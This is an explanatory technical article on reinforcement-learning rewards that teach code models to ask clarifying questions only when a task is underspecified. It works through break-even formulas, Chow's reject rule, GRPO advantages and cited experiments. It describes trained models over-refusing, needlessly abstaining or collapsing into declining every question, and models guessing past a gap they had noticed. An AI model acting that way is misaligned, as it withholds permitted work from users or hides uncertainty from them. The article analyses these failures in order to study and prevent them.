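# Rewarding code models for asking only when a task is underspecified

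## What the reward pays for, and why code models guess without it

Language models that write code are usually trained in part by reinforcement learning, in which a program runs the model's code against a set of tests and the model earns a reward when the tests pass. This works well when the task contains everything a correct solution needs. When a task is underspecified, meaning that it omits information needed to tell a right solution from a wrong one, the model can guess or stop and ask, but the tests can reward only the guess. One proposed remedy, a two-sided reward, gives the model a reward for asking when the task is underspecified and a penalty for asking when it is complete.

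A small Python function shows the choice. HumanEval, a set of 164 hand-written programming problems, contains a task that adds 1 to every element of a list. Wu, Khaku and colleagues (2025), in *ClarifyCoder*, use a version with the amount left out:

```python
def incr_list(l: list):
    """Return list with elements incremented by a number."""
```

A model that guesses might return `[x + 1 for x in l]`. The code runs and looks finished, but it is right only if the requester wanted to add 1. A model that asks might reply, "By what number should each element increase?" The requester can answer in a word, while no model, however capable, can work out the number from the task statement.

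Wu and colleagues also show two real responses to a neighbouring HumanEval problem whose description breaks off after "two distinct elements in the list that". DeepSeek Coder, an open code model, wrote a function that returns True if any value occurs twice. A copy they had trained on examples of clarifying questions pointed out that the description was incomplete and asked what the function should return if there are two distinct elements. The copy was right to ask, but its question was slightly off target, because the description already gives the return value and is missing the condition.

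### How a test-based reward scores a question

Masud, Wasi and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks*, a survey of more than 50 papers, list test execution as the primary reward both for writing code from a description and for fixing issues in a repository. The conventional form is binary. If $r(x,y)$ is the share of tests that program $y$ passes on problem $x$, then the reward, as Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, define it, is

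$$R_{\text{bin}}(x,y) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } r(x,y) = 1,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Training for coding agents, which read and edit whole repositories, follows the same rule. *SWE-Master* (2026) uses a base reward of 1 if the agent's patch passes every test, both for the behaviour to be fixed and for the behaviour that already worked, and 0 otherwise. In *SWE-MiniSandbox* (2026), any run without a successfully submitted patch earns 0. An agent that ends its run with a question has submitted nothing, so it scores the same as an agent with a broken patch.

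*SWE-Master* adds a rule that further encourages answering. Early in training, about 20% of runs used up their budget without submitting, and roughly 24% of those runs already contained a working fix. The training system therefore submits whatever code exists when the budget runs out and gives half the reward if it passes. This is sensible when the task is fully specified and the agent is slow to submit. On an underspecified task, it would reward a guess that the agent had not chosen to submit.

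If the model puts probability $p$ on the requester wanting 1, guessing 1 earns $p$ on average and asking earns 0, so guessing is better even at $p = 0.01$. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) state the general result that if a grader gives 1 to right answers and 0 to wrong answers and abstentions, abstaining is never the best response, whatever the test-taker believes about which answers are right. They count requests for clarification among the responses that earn no credit, and they list SWE-bench, a benchmark of real repository issues, among the evaluations that grade this way.

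Kalai and colleagues exclude from their definition of an error any mistake that nobody can judge from the prompt and response alone, such as an answer about cellphones to a user who meant land lines. A missing increment is such a case. The comparison of $p$ with 0 still holds, because it requires only uncertainty about what the grader will accept, and hidden intent is one source of it.

Some developers reward the share of tests passed instead of requiring all of them, but this still favors guessing over asking. A function that adds the wrong amount earns some reward because it passes a test on an empty list, while a question passes no tests and earns 0.

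How a reward changes the model depends on the training algorithm. A common choice is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which needs no separate model to estimate how good a response is. The model writes several responses to the same prompt (16 in the experiments of Li and colleagues), and these form a group. Each response $i$ then gets an advantage

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma + \varepsilon},$$

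where $r_i$ is its reward, $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group, and $\varepsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

In a group of eight responses to `incr_list`, scored by tests that expect an increment of 1, five might add 1 and pass, two add some other number and fail, and one ask a question. The mean reward is 0.625 and the standard deviation about 0.48, so each passing response has an advantage of about +0.77 and each of the other three about −1.29. Training therefore discourages the question exactly as much as the wrong code. If the tests expect 7 and no response adds 7, all eight rewards are 0 and the group provides no training signal; the training method in *Co-Evolving Policy and Reward for Code Generation*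 (2026) skips such groups. Because a question always scores 0, it can never score above its group's average. *SWE-Master* uses a variant that compares each response with the average of the others and does not divide by the standard deviation, which changes the sizes of these advantages but not their signs.

All this assumes that a question ends the attempt. If a user can reply before the work goes on, a test-based reward can indirectly reward asking, since the reply supplies the missing detail and the finished code passes. Even then, rewarding only passing code does not teach a model to ask well. *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents* (2025), whose tasks include locating the relevant functions in a repository, found that models trained only on task success gradually became less proactive. Agents with no incentive for how they interact tended to send many low-quality questions instead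 of asking about what was blocking them.

Reinforcement learning is not the only source of the guessing. In *HumanEvalComm*, Wu and Fard (2024) removed or garbled information in HumanEval problems and told code models that they could either write code or ask. More than 60% of the responses were still code. Wu and colleagues suspect that the guessing comes from the earlier stage of training, in which models imitate example responses to instructions that are always precise enough to carry out. Models also guess outside of coding. In *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (2026), seven models in general conversation asked a follow-up question on fewer than 11% of underspecified queries. Much of the guessing therefore probably exists before training with a binary test reward, which gives the model no reason to stop.

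### Ambiguous, incomplete and inconsistent statements

Wu and colleagues use sets of programs to define three kinds of defective task statement. Let $R$ be the requirements in the statement, $H$ the set of all programs that satisfy $R$, and $H^*$ the set of programs that pass the tests or meet the user's intent. The model has access to $R$ but not $H^*$.

A statement is ambiguous if $H^*$ is a proper subset of $H$, meaning that at least one program meets every stated requirement and is still wrong. For example, "incremented by a number" is ambiguous because adding 1 and adding 5 both satisfy it, but the requester wants only one of them.

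A statement is incomplete if there is a requirement $r_{\text{missing}}$, absent from $R$, that would narrow $H$ to exactly $H^*$:

$$H^* = \{h : h \text{ satisfies } R \cup \{r_{\text{missing}}\}\} \subset H.$$

An example is a specification that omits to say that the function must raise an error on null input.

A statement is inconsistent if $H$ is empty, because two requirements conflict and no program can satisfy both. For example, the description of `incr_list` might say to add 1 while its worked example turns `[1, 2, 3]` into `[3, 4, 5]`.

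Ambiguity and incompleteness are hard to separate under these definitions. Wu and colleagues note that every incomplete problem is also ambiguous. The converse holds unless we limit what counts as a requirement, because any ambiguous problem could be said to lack the requirement "the program must belong to $H^*$". In practice, the difference is in how the problem is worded. Wu and Fard call a statement ambiguous when it can mean several things and incomplete when a concept or condition is absent. Their incomplete version of `incr_list` stops after the word "incremented" and has no worked examples.

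An inconsistent task is also underspecified, because the model lacks information about which requirement the user would give up.

A task is underspecified only if the model can't fill the gaps from anything it can consult. *HumanEvalComm*'s ambiguous version of `incr_list` gives the increment only as "by a number", but the worked examples still turn `[1, 2, 3]` into `[2, 3, 4]`, so the amount is 1 and the model doesn't need to ask. Wu and Fard ran into this problem while building the benchmark and responded by mixing wrong alternatives into the text, for instance by changing "descendingly" to "descendingly or ascendingly". An agent working in a repository may find the missing amount in an existing test or in the code that calls the function.

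### Four reasons to stop without a solution

Abstention, in the broad sense, means ending without a solution, and asking is one form of it. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of abstention in language models, sorts the causes into three: the query, the model's knowledge and human values. For a coding model, it helps to split the first cause in two, which gives four behaviours that can look much the same from outside.

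Asking for missing information is the right response to `incr_list`, because the programming is trivial and a stronger model would have no better way to know the number. When a model declines because a task is too hard, the statement may be perfect, and a stronger model, or the same one with more time, might succeed. Reporting that a task is impossible fits a request such as a program that prints the largest prime number, where no added detail would help and the user would have to want something else. An inconsistent request is similar in that no program satisfies it as written, but the contradictory `incr_list` needs only one reply from the user to become solvable. Refusing a harmful request has nothing to do with whether the model could carry it out, since the statement can be clear and the code easy to write.

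Rewarding a model for declining hard tasks does not automatically teach it to ask. *TIAR* (2026) analyses a reward of +1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. If an attempt has probability $p$ of being right, its average reward is $p - (1 - p) = 2p - 1$, so abstaining is better only when $p$ is below 0.5. This is confidence-based abstention, in which the model should stop when it is likely to be wrong, whatever the reason. Suppose the model assigns a 70% probability to the user of `incr_list` wanting 1. Guessing gets 0.4 on average and asking gets 0, so the model keeps guessing even though the statement is plainly missing something.

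The three causes of abstention in the survey by Wen and colleagues may be less separate inside the model than in the survey. Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, wrote matched pairs of prompts for each cause. One pair is about when the film *Casino Royale* came out, with and without the year that identifies which film; another is about who wrote a novel, which is real in one question and invented in the other; a third requests a tutorial, on picking a lock or on planning meals. For each cause, they computed the average difference in the model's internal activity between the two halves of the pairs, then added that difference to the activity while the model was running. This made Qwen3-4B, a small open model, abstain more, and the difference computed from one cause also shifted abstention for the others. Training a model to ask could therefore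 plausibly change how often it refuses or gives up. The experiment does not establish this, because it involved no training and only altered activity in small models answering short questions and instructions.

### The four payoffs

A task is either fully specified or underspecified, and the model either asks or attempts a solution, which gives four cases. The table shows the reward for each case under a binary test reward and under Judge-Then-Solve, a method from *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) that trains models to abstain on questions that lack information. The paper's experiments do not involve code, and for Judge-Then-Solve, "asks" means any abstention.

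| | Model answers | Model asks |
|---|---|---|
| Complete task | Solution payoff. Tests: 1 if right, 0 if wrong. Judge-Then-Solve: the same. | Charge for a needless question. Tests: 0. Judge-Then-Solve: −1. |
| Underspecified task | Guess payoff. Tests: 1 if the guess happens to match, otherwise 0. Judge-Then-Solve: 0. | Payment for a needed question. Tests: 0. Judge-Then-Solve: 1. |

Over-abstention, the top right cell, is asking or declining on a complete task. Under-abstention, the bottom left cell, is guessing on an underspecified one. Itai and colleagues measure over-abstention as the fraction of answerable queries on which the model abstains. The corresponding rate for under-abstention is the fraction of underspecified tasks on which the model answers. The two rates need to be reported separately because a model that always asks has an under-abstention rate of 0% but an over-abstention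 rate of 100%.

With the Judge-Then-Solve values, all seven guesses at `incr_list` now earn 0, including the five that happened to match, and the one response that asks a question earns 1. The question's advantage is about +2.65, compared with −0.38 for each guess. Computing this reward requires a label marking the task as underspecified, which the tests do not supply.

Penalizing questions on complete tasks matters most when the model finds those tasks hard. If every attempt at such a task fails, a question that earns 0 scores no worse than an answer, and only a negative reward makes it score worse. *Abstain-R1* (2026), also outside code, compared penalties of 0, 0.5 and 1 for abstaining on answerable questions. With no penalty, the reward is one-sided, because it rewards abstention where it is needed without penalizing it elsewhere. The model trained this way did best on unanswerable questions,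 but its accuracy on answerable ones fell sharply and its needless refusals rose substantially.

"Two-sided" is a description, not a standard term in the field, so searching for it will miss most of the relevant work. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap* calls its version a structured reward for abstention, and *Abstain-R1* refers to a penalty for incorrect abstention.

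## Theory: when the payoffs make asking worthwhile

A model can rarely be certain that a task is underspecified, because the missing detail may be somewhere it has not looked. The four payoffs determine a break-even probability. Asking has a higher average payoff than answering when the probability that the task is underspecified is above this value.

### The break-even probability

Suppose asking earns $a$ on an underspecified task and loses $c$ on a complete one. Guessing loses $d$ on an underspecified task, and answering earns $m$ on average on a complete one. If the task is underspecified with probability $q$, the average rewards are

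$$E[\text{ask}] = qa - (1-q)c, \qquad E[\text{answer}] = -qd + (1-q)m.$$

Asking is better when $q(a+d) > (1-q)(c+m)$, which rearranges to

$$q > \frac{c+m}{a+d+c+m}.$$

The numerator is the model's loss from asking about a fully specified task, which is the penalty for asking plus the reward it would have earned by answering. The denominator is that loss plus $a+d$, the model's gain from asking about an underspecified task.

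The table below sets $a=1$ and $d=0$, as Judge-Then-Solve does, and takes $m$ to be the model's pass rate on complete tasks. The values are calculated from the formula, not measured.

| Pass rate $m$ | $c=0$ | $c=0.5$ | $c=1$ | $c=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| 0.2 | 0.17 | 0.41 | 0.55 | 0.69 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.67 |

With a penalty of 1 for needless questions, the model should ask when the probability of a gap is above 0.64 on an easy task and above 0.55 on a hard one. Without the penalty, the thresholds fall to 0.44 and 0.17. A model that estimates a 20% chance of a gap in both tasks should then answer the easy one and ask about the hard one. *Abstain-R1* found an effect in the same direction outside code, where removing the penalty led to many more needless refusals.

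Reducing the reward for asking, $a$, would not fix this. In terms of odds, the condition for asking is $q/(1-q) > (c+m)/(a+d)$. The odds needed on a task with a pass rate of 0.8 are $(c+0.8)/(c+0.2)$ times those needed on a task with a pass rate of 0.2. That ratio is 4 when $c=0$ and 1.5 when $c=1$, whatever $a$ and $d$ are. Lowering $a$ raises the required odds by the same factor on easy and hard tasks, while raising $c$ makes them depend less on difficulty.

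Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derived the general version of this formula for any decision between two classes with a table of costs. His two "reasonableness" conditions require that a wrong label always cost more than the right one. Applied to asking, they require $a > -d$, so that asking beats guessing on an underspecified task, and $m > -c$, so that answering beats asking on a complete one. If only one condition holds, the best policy is to do the same thing on every task.

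A binary test reward violates the first condition, because lucky guesses make $d$ negative while $a$ is 0. The second condition fails when there is no charge and the model never solves the task, because $m$ and $c$ are then both 0.

Rewarding lucky guesses makes asking less worthwhile, even when questions are also rewarded. Suppose a guess at `incr_list` matches the tests 70% of the time and is rewarded when it does, so that $d=-0.7$. With $a=c=1$ and a pass rate of 0.8, the break-even probability rises from 0.64 to 0.86. Judge-Then-Solve avoids this by giving no reward for lucky guesses.

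Elkan also shows how easily a designer can count a loss twice. A well-known dataset on German loan applicants assigns a cost of 1 to turning away a good customer and 0 to turning away a bad one. The bank's cash flow is the same in both cases, so the two costs should be equal. The 1 is the profit the bank would have made by approving the loan, which belongs in the payoff for approving. Similarly, $m$ already accounts for the solution a model doesn't write when it asks. If $c$ is meant to reflect real harm, it should cover only the further harm of a needless question, such as the interruption.

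The harm from a wrong guess can also differ from task to task. In another of Elkan's examples, a bank that refuses a card payment gains \$20 if the payment is fraudulent and loses \$20 if it is legitimate. If the bank approves a payment of $x$ dollars, it loses $x$ if the payment is fraudulent and earns $0.02x$ if it is legitimate. By the formula above, the bank should refuse a \$10 payment when the probability of fraud exceeds about 40%, and a \$1,000 payment when it exceeds about 4%. Coding tasks differ in a similar way: a user can correct a formatting function in a minute, but not a script that has deleted customer records. A single value of $d$ for all tasks would not account for this difference.

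### What a question is worth when the user replies

In the cases so far, asking a question ended the attempt and earned a reward set by the developer. When a user can reply, the value of a question comes from what the reply makes possible. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) traces this idea to work on interactive systems, including Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999).

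Horvitz described LookOut, a program that read a user's email and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule a meeting. He assigned a utility to each of four outcomes, for acting or not acting when the user did or did not have that goal, and found the probability $p^*$ at which acting and not acting had equal expected utility. LookOut could also ask the user. One of his principles was that a system should consider "the costs of potentially bothering a user needlessly" when it asks.

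Suppose a question costs $k$, the user always replies, and the model then passes the tests at rate $m$. Without the reply, it passes an underspecified task at a lower rate $g$. Asking earns $m-k$ on every task, and answering at once earns $(1-q)m + qg$ on average, so asking is better when

$$q > \frac{k}{m-g}.$$

This is the earlier formula with $a=m-k$, $c=k-m$ and $d=-g$. The charge can be negative here because the model still produces a solution after asking a needless question.

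Difficulty now has the opposite effect. Suppose a question carries a penalty of 0.1 and the model's guess matches the user's intent one time in eight. At a pass rate of 0.8, $g$ is 0.1 and the break-even probability is 0.14. At a pass rate of 0.2, $g$ is 0.025 and the break-even probability is 0.57. The reply is worth less on the hard task because the model usually can't turn it into working code. A one-sided reward for ending with a question therefore encourages questions on the tasks where a real reply would help least.

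*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) builds the comparison into an assistant called REVOIR. The assistant maintains probabilities over what the user might want, simulates the benefit of acting after a reply, subtracts a penalty for asking, and asks only if the result is better than acting now. The question that most reduces uncertainty isn't always worth asking by this test. "Should the loop variable be `i` or `x`?" may resolve an even split in the assistant's probabilities, but the answer doesn't change whether the code passes, so any penalty makes the question not worth asking. On assistance problems, REVOIR achieved greater task success with fewer questions than several alternatives, including fine-tuning on clarifying questions and choosing the questions that remove the most uncertainty.

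### The share of underspecified tasks in training

The break-even formula also applies to a whole training set. Let $q$ be the share of tasks that are underspecified and $m$ the average pass rate on the rest. A model that always asks earns $qa-(1-q)c$ per task, and a model that always answers earns $-qd+(1-q)m$. Always asking earns more when $q$ exceeds the same threshold, $(c+m)/(a+d+c+m)$.

Suppose half the tasks in a set are underspecified, with $a=1$, $d=0$ and a pass rate of 0.8. Without a penalty for asking on fully specified tasks, always asking earns 0.5 per task and always answering earns 0.4. A penalty of 1 reduces always asking to 0 and leaves always answering at 0.4. When the penalty equals the reward for asking and $d$ is 0, always asking can never beat always answering on an evenly split set. A model that could tell the two kinds of task apart perfectly would earn 0.9 with or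 without the penalty.

These comparisons matter most early in training, when the model may be poor at distinguishing underspecified tasks from fully specified ones. If it can't distinguish them at all, $q$ is the same for every task, and its best policy is to ask on all of them or on none.

The share of underspecified tasks in training also affects how the model behaves in deployment. Suppose half the tasks are underspecified in training, but only one in ten is in deployment. If a task's wording implies an 80% chance of a gap in training (odds of 4 to 1), the same wording implies only a 31% chance in deployment (odds of 4 to 9). That is well below the break-even value of 64%, but a model that keeps its training habits will still ask.

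Under Elkan's correction, developers could match deployment by adding complete tasks until they outnumber underspecified ones nine to one. If they kept the even split and changed the reward instead, $(c+m)/(a+d)$ would have to be nine times as large, which in this example means raising the charge from 1 to 15.4. Elkan's result assumes that each kind of task looks the same in training and in use, which may not hold when developers make underspecified tasks by deleting sentences from complete ones. For the standard learning methods he examined, he recommended leaving the training data as it was, estimating the probabilities and then applying the threshold.

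### Chow's rule and the difference between missing and hard

Confidence-based abstention, the approach in *TIAR*, needs no label for underspecified tasks. In its general form, a correct answer earns +1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer $-\lambda$. If the model's answer has probability $p$ of being right, answering earns $p-\lambda(1-p)$ on average, which is more than 0 when

$$p > \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}.$$

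*TIAR* uses $\lambda=1$, hence its threshold of 50%. With $\lambda=9$ the threshold is 90%.

The rule goes back to Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), which derived the best rule for a pattern-recognition system that can reject an input instead of classifying it. In his model, as *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2023) describes it, errors and rejections each carry a penalty, and the classifier should abstain when the expected penalty for predicting exceeds the penalty for rejecting. Adding a constant to every payoff or multiplying them all by the same positive number doesn't change the best decision, so the version with $\lambda$ is the same rule on a different scale.

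*Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that Chow's rule is guaranteed to be optimal only if the probability estimates are correct, and proposed separate thresholds for different classes. In *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) note that the threshold describes how a rational agent would behave, and that a model trained on the same rewards can fail to follow it at all.

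Even with perfect probabilities, the rule cannot distinguish a missing requirement from a hard problem. Suppose the model could write `incr_list` flawlessly but believes there is a 60% chance that the user wants to add 1. Suppose it also has a fully specified scheduling problem that it solves 60% of the time. In both cases $p$ is 0.6, so the average reward for answering is the same, and abstaining earns 0 on both. The model should therefore answer both when $\lambda$ is below 1.5 and decline both when it is above 1.5.

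A two-sided reward separates the two cases. With $a=c=1$ and $d=0$, asking about the increment earns 1 and guessing earns 0. On the scheduling problem, asking loses 1 and answering earns 0.6 on average. The reward can separate them because it uses the label, which contains information that isn't in $p$. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) uses such a label for ambiguous queries. It adds an end-of-response bonus whose sign depends on whether the query was ambiguous. The bonus alone doesn't teach the model what to ask, so a second reward scores each question by how much the user's reply raises the likelihood of the correct answer.

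### What changing the penalty did in practice

Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, tested the +1, 0, $-\lambda$ reward under the name Reinforced Hesitation. They trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, on 80,000 logic puzzles about islanders who either always tell the truth or always lie. A typical puzzle contains statements from five to seven islanders, and the model must classify each islander. About two thirds of the puzzles were easy and the rest were hard. They prompted the model to write "I don't know" if it wasn't confident, and ran separate training runs with six values of $\lambda$.

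| $\lambda$ | Chow's threshold | What the trained model did |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Almost never abstained; 84% of its answers were right |
| 1 | 0.50 | Abstained on about 20% of puzzles; 95% of its answers were right |
| 2 | 0.67 | Abstained on no more than about 30%; 97% of its answers were right |
| 5 | 0.83 | Solved 66% of all puzzles and got under 1% wrong |
| 10 | 0.91 | Abstained on about 40%; over 99% of its answers were right |
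| 20 | 0.95 | Abstained on everything |

The error rate at $\lambda=5$ is calculated from the model's scores under different penalties. For $\lambda=10$, the main text gives an abstention rate of about 40%, but an appendix caption gives 20–30%. The higher figure fits the breakdown by difficulty better, because the model abstained on roughly 10% of easy puzzles and over 95% of hard ones.

As $\lambda$ increases from 0 to 10 and the penalty for errors rises, the models give fewer and more reliable answers, which is the direction Chow's rule predicts. During training, however, the $\lambda=10$ model was abstaining on about 90% of all puzzles around step 80 of 312, and then went back to answering most of the easy ones.

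The result at $\lambda=20$ differs from the rule's prediction. Mohamadi and colleagues also scored each model under penalties other than its training penalty. With a penalty of 20, the $\lambda=10$ model earned 0.559 per puzzle, while a model that always abstains earns 0. The same small model could therefore have learned a much better policy, but training with $\lambda=20$ did not produce it.

Every puzzle contained all the information needed to solve it, so the experiment shows that a model can learn to decline hard problems, but not that it can learn to notice missing information. A length limit also caused some of the hesitation. A response that exceeded 4,096 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word) scored $-1.5\lambda$, which is worse than a wrong answer. Before training, about 90% of responses to hard puzzles were too long.

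Mohamadi and colleagues queried a model again whenever it abstained, allowing up to 64 attempts per puzzle and stopping at the first answer. This raised the share of puzzles the $\lambda=1$ model solved from 77.5% to 92.5%. Another attempt helps when the first line of reasoning went wrong. It would not help with `incr_list`, because the model would have no more information about the increment on the 64th attempt than on the first, and the procedure would continue until the model guessed.

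Information did seem to be missing in one of their tests of larger models. In this grade-school maths problem, one worker gets a 40% raise, a colleague's salary "increased simultaneously", and the task is to find their total pay. The prompt set the penalty for a wrong answer at 5. DeepSeek-V3 wrote that the colleague's raise was unspecified and that the safest response was "I don't know". It then answered 99,076.92, the total if both salaries rose by 40%, and the grader marked this wrong. The model had identified the gap and the penalty, but stating the payoffs in the prompt wasn't enough to make it abstain.

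### A fixed payment for stopping

A developer can reward abstaining instead of penalizing errors. *Knowing When to Quit* (Davidov, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) assigns a reward of 1 to a correct answer, 0 to a wrong answer and a fixed $r_\perp$ between 0 and 1 to an abstention. The model should then abstain when its chance of success falls below $r_\perp$. This is Chow's rule again, with $r_\perp=\lambda/(1+\lambda)$, so a reward of 0.5 for abstaining leads to the same decisions as a penalty of $\lambda=1$ for a wrong answer.

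Their contribution is to apply the rule at every token instead of once. They train a small network on the model's internal activity to predict whether the final answer will be correct, and cut off the response when the prediction drops below a threshold. The model itself isn't trained to abstain. They prove that, with perfect predictions, this never does worse on average than letting every response finish or deciding from the prompt alone. It can do worse than deciding at a fixed later point, because some responses that seem likely to fail end up correct.

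On competition mathematics, Qwen2.5-Math-7B normally solved 43% of problems. When the method withheld 90% of the model's responses, 91% of the rest were correct, compared with 75% for the best alternative. For Phi-3-mini, which normally solved 16%, the figures were 64% and 34%. These results measure how well the method identifies likely failures, and none of the experiments involved asking a user questions.

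A fixed payment has the same limitation as a fixed penalty, because stopping earns $r_\perp$ whether the problem is hard or incomplete. Davidov and colleagues suggest letting the payment vary with the state of the attempt, since a nearly finished solution may be worth continuing. A two-sided reward also varies the payment. Stopping then earns $qa-(1-q)c$ on average, which with $a=c=1$ rises from −1 when the task is certainly complete to 1 when it is certainly underspecified.

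For a coding agent, $q$ can change during the attempt as the agent reads files. Suppose there is a 70% chance that the increment for `incr_list` appears nowhere in the repository, and the pass rate once the agent has it is 0.8. With $a=c=1$ and $d=0$, asking at once earns 0.4 on average and answering at once earns at most 0.24. If a search would settle whether the increment is there, searching first and asking only if it is missing earns 0.94 on average, minus any penalty for searching. The break-even probability favors asking over answering here, but searching first is better than both if its penalty is below 0.54.

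## Theory and small tests: why training can end in always asking or never asking

The break-even probability shows which choice earns more on average, but training doesn't compute it. GRPO updates the model by comparing responses within each group, and the resulting policy can be far from the best one, as in Mohamadi and colleagues' run with a penalty of 20. Other training runs have produced a coding model that abstained on every test task and search agents that refused almost everything.

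### Three groups of eight

Suppose a designer gives a small bonus of 0.1 for any question. On a complete but hard task, seven responses attempt a solution, fail and earn 0, while one asks a question. The mean reward is 0.0125 and the standard deviation is about 0.033, so the question's advantage is

$$\frac{0.1-0.0125}{0.033} \approx 2.65,$$

and each failed attempt has an advantage of −0.38. With a bonus of 1, the mean and the standard deviation would both be ten times as large, and the advantages would be the same. Dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale of the rewards, so a tiny bonus encourages this needless question as strongly as a full payment would.

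If asking instead carries a penalty of 1, the question's advantage becomes −2.65 and each failed attempt gets +0.38. Training then makes the failed attempts slightly more likely, because they scored higher than the question, the only alternative in the group. A penalty of 0.1 would have the same effect.

The third group is for an underspecified task, and none of its eight responses asks a question. If a guess earns 0, as in Judge-Then-Solve, all eight score 0 and every advantage is 0. Raising the reward for asking would change nothing, because no response earned it. A model that asks on 1% of its attempts at such a task will produce a group with no questions 92% of the time, since $0.99^8 \approx 0.92$. A model that asks on 10% will do so 43% of the time.

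At the other extreme, if all eight responses to a complete task ask a question, each loses 1, so they all have the same score and the group again provides no signal. A penalty for needless questions can discourage asking only while some responses in the group still attempt the task.

### How a model can stop answering altogether

In *Abstention as an Action*, Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) analyse what happens under the +1, 0, $-\lambda$ reward as abstention becomes common. They prove that a model trained on this reward can drift toward answering nothing instead of following Chow's rule.

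Their model first decides whether to answer. It answers with probability $\sigma(v) = 1/(1+e^{-v})$, where $v$ is a number that training adjusts. Reinforcement learning commonly includes a KL penalty, which lowers the reward by $\beta$ times a measure of how far the model's output probabilities have moved from the base model's. Developers generally expect this penalty to keep the model close to its starting behaviour.

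For a question that the model would answer correctly with probability $q$, the gradient (the direction and size of the change to $v$) is

$$\sigma'(v)\,\big[(1+\lambda)q - \lambda - \beta(v - v_0)\big],$$

where $v_0$ is the base model's value of $v$. The terms with $\lambda$ are the average reward for answering, and the last term is the pull back toward the base model. Both are multiplied by $\sigma'(v)$, which equals $\sigma(v)(1-\sigma(v))$. This factor is 0.25 when the model answers half the time, but only about 0.001 when it answers one time in a thousand. The pull back toward the base model therefore fades along with the reward gradient, just when the model has stopped answering and would need it most.

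This alone does not cause a collapse. If the model had a separate $v$ for every question, then for small $\beta$ each one would settle on the side of the threshold that Chow's rule recommends. Che and colleagues' proof requires three conditions to hold together:

- Answering everything loses reward on average, meaning that the average probability of being right is below Chow's threshold.
- The decisions on different questions depend on shared parameters and a signal that stays within fixed limits, so discouraging answers to hard questions also discourages answers to easy ones.
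- Abstaining is an action that the model can choose during training.

In one of their simulations, the model is right 90% of the time on half the questions and 20% of the time on the other half, with $\lambda = 4.5$. Answering everything earns about −1.48 per question and answering nothing earns 0. Answering only the easier half would earn about 0.23, but the model has only a noisy signal of which questions those are. When that signal was strong, the best policy answered 47% of questions and earned 0.199 on average, but after 10,000 steps the trained model answered none. With $\lambda = 1$, answering everything no longer lost reward on average, and the model didn't stop answering.

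The KL penalty can't rule out total abstention, because the penalty for never answering is finite. For a base model that answers 88% of questions, the KL distance to never answering is about 2.1. At typical values of $\beta$, between 0.001 and 0.05, the penalty is at most about 0.11, which is small next to the 1.48 that the model loses by answering everything. A bonus for varied outputs also fades as the model stops answering. A KL penalty computed in the opposite direction would grow without limit as the probability of answering approaches 0, but developers don't normally use this version.

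The collapse can be hard to notice in a training log because the average reward looks like steady progress. It starts negative and rises toward 0, roughly as $-1/t$ after $t$ steps. The model eventually starts answering again as it learns to separate the questions, but this can take far longer than a normal training run.

### Why normalization moves the threshold to one half

GRPO changes the result further by dividing by the standard deviation. Suppose seven of eight responses abstain and one answers. If the answer is right, its advantage is +2.65. If it is wrong, its advantage is −2.65, whether the penalty is 1 or 9. In a group of $G$ responses, the lone answer's advantage is always $\pm\sqrt{G-1}$, so when answers are rare its average is

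$$(2q-1)\sqrt{G-1}.$$

This is positive whenever $q$ is above one half. At $\lambda = 4.5$, Chow's threshold is 0.82, so the model should decline a question that it would get right 70% of the time. Answering such a question earns −0.65 on average, but after normalization the lone answer's average advantage is about +1.06, so training encourages the model to answer when it should decline.

As answers to that question become more common, groups contain several of them, the size of the penalty matters again, and training pushes the other way. Che and colleagues calculate that the answering rate on such questions settles near $1/G$, so it depends more on how many responses the developer samples per prompt than on the penalty. They checked the calculation by enumerating every possible group. They also trained a small decision layer on fixed outputs of a real model, and again found that the size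 of the penalty made no difference when answers were rare.

Some training systems discard groups in which every response has the same reward and sample new ones. This does not prevent the collapse. Each step has a larger effect because every group contributes to it, but the system has to sample proportionally more responses to fill it, so the average change from the reward per sampled response is exactly the same.

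### Tests on language models

Che and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters on short factual questions, mixed so that answering everything would lose reward. They made each response begin with a one-token marker for either answering or refusing, so they could read the probability of answering directly. For these tests they used a training method that does not divide by the standard deviation, so that step could not have caused the collapse.

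They followed 500 held-out questions that the 1.5B model could answer well. In all three runs, the median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less within ten training steps, and to 0.00002 or less by step 8,000. When forced to answer, the model was still right 94–97% of the time.

Che and colleagues traced the collapse to the reward signal from questions the model usually got wrong. In a control run, they removed that signal and kept everything else the same, including the KL penalty, and the median probability of answering on the 500 questions stayed at 1.000. At the end of the collapsed runs, the reward gradient on a fixed set of questions was 0, compared with 108 in the control, and the gradient from the KL penalty on answering was also practically 0.

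The 7B model started out more cautious, answering only 51% of the questions it could answer when given the option to abstain. Its probability of answering still collapsed by step 10 and stayed near 0.01% for roughly 6,000 steps. It then recovered between steps 6,300 and 7,900, ending with a median of 1.0 but a mean of 0.65, so the model still declined many questions. This was a single run, and no 1.5B run recovered within 8,000 steps.

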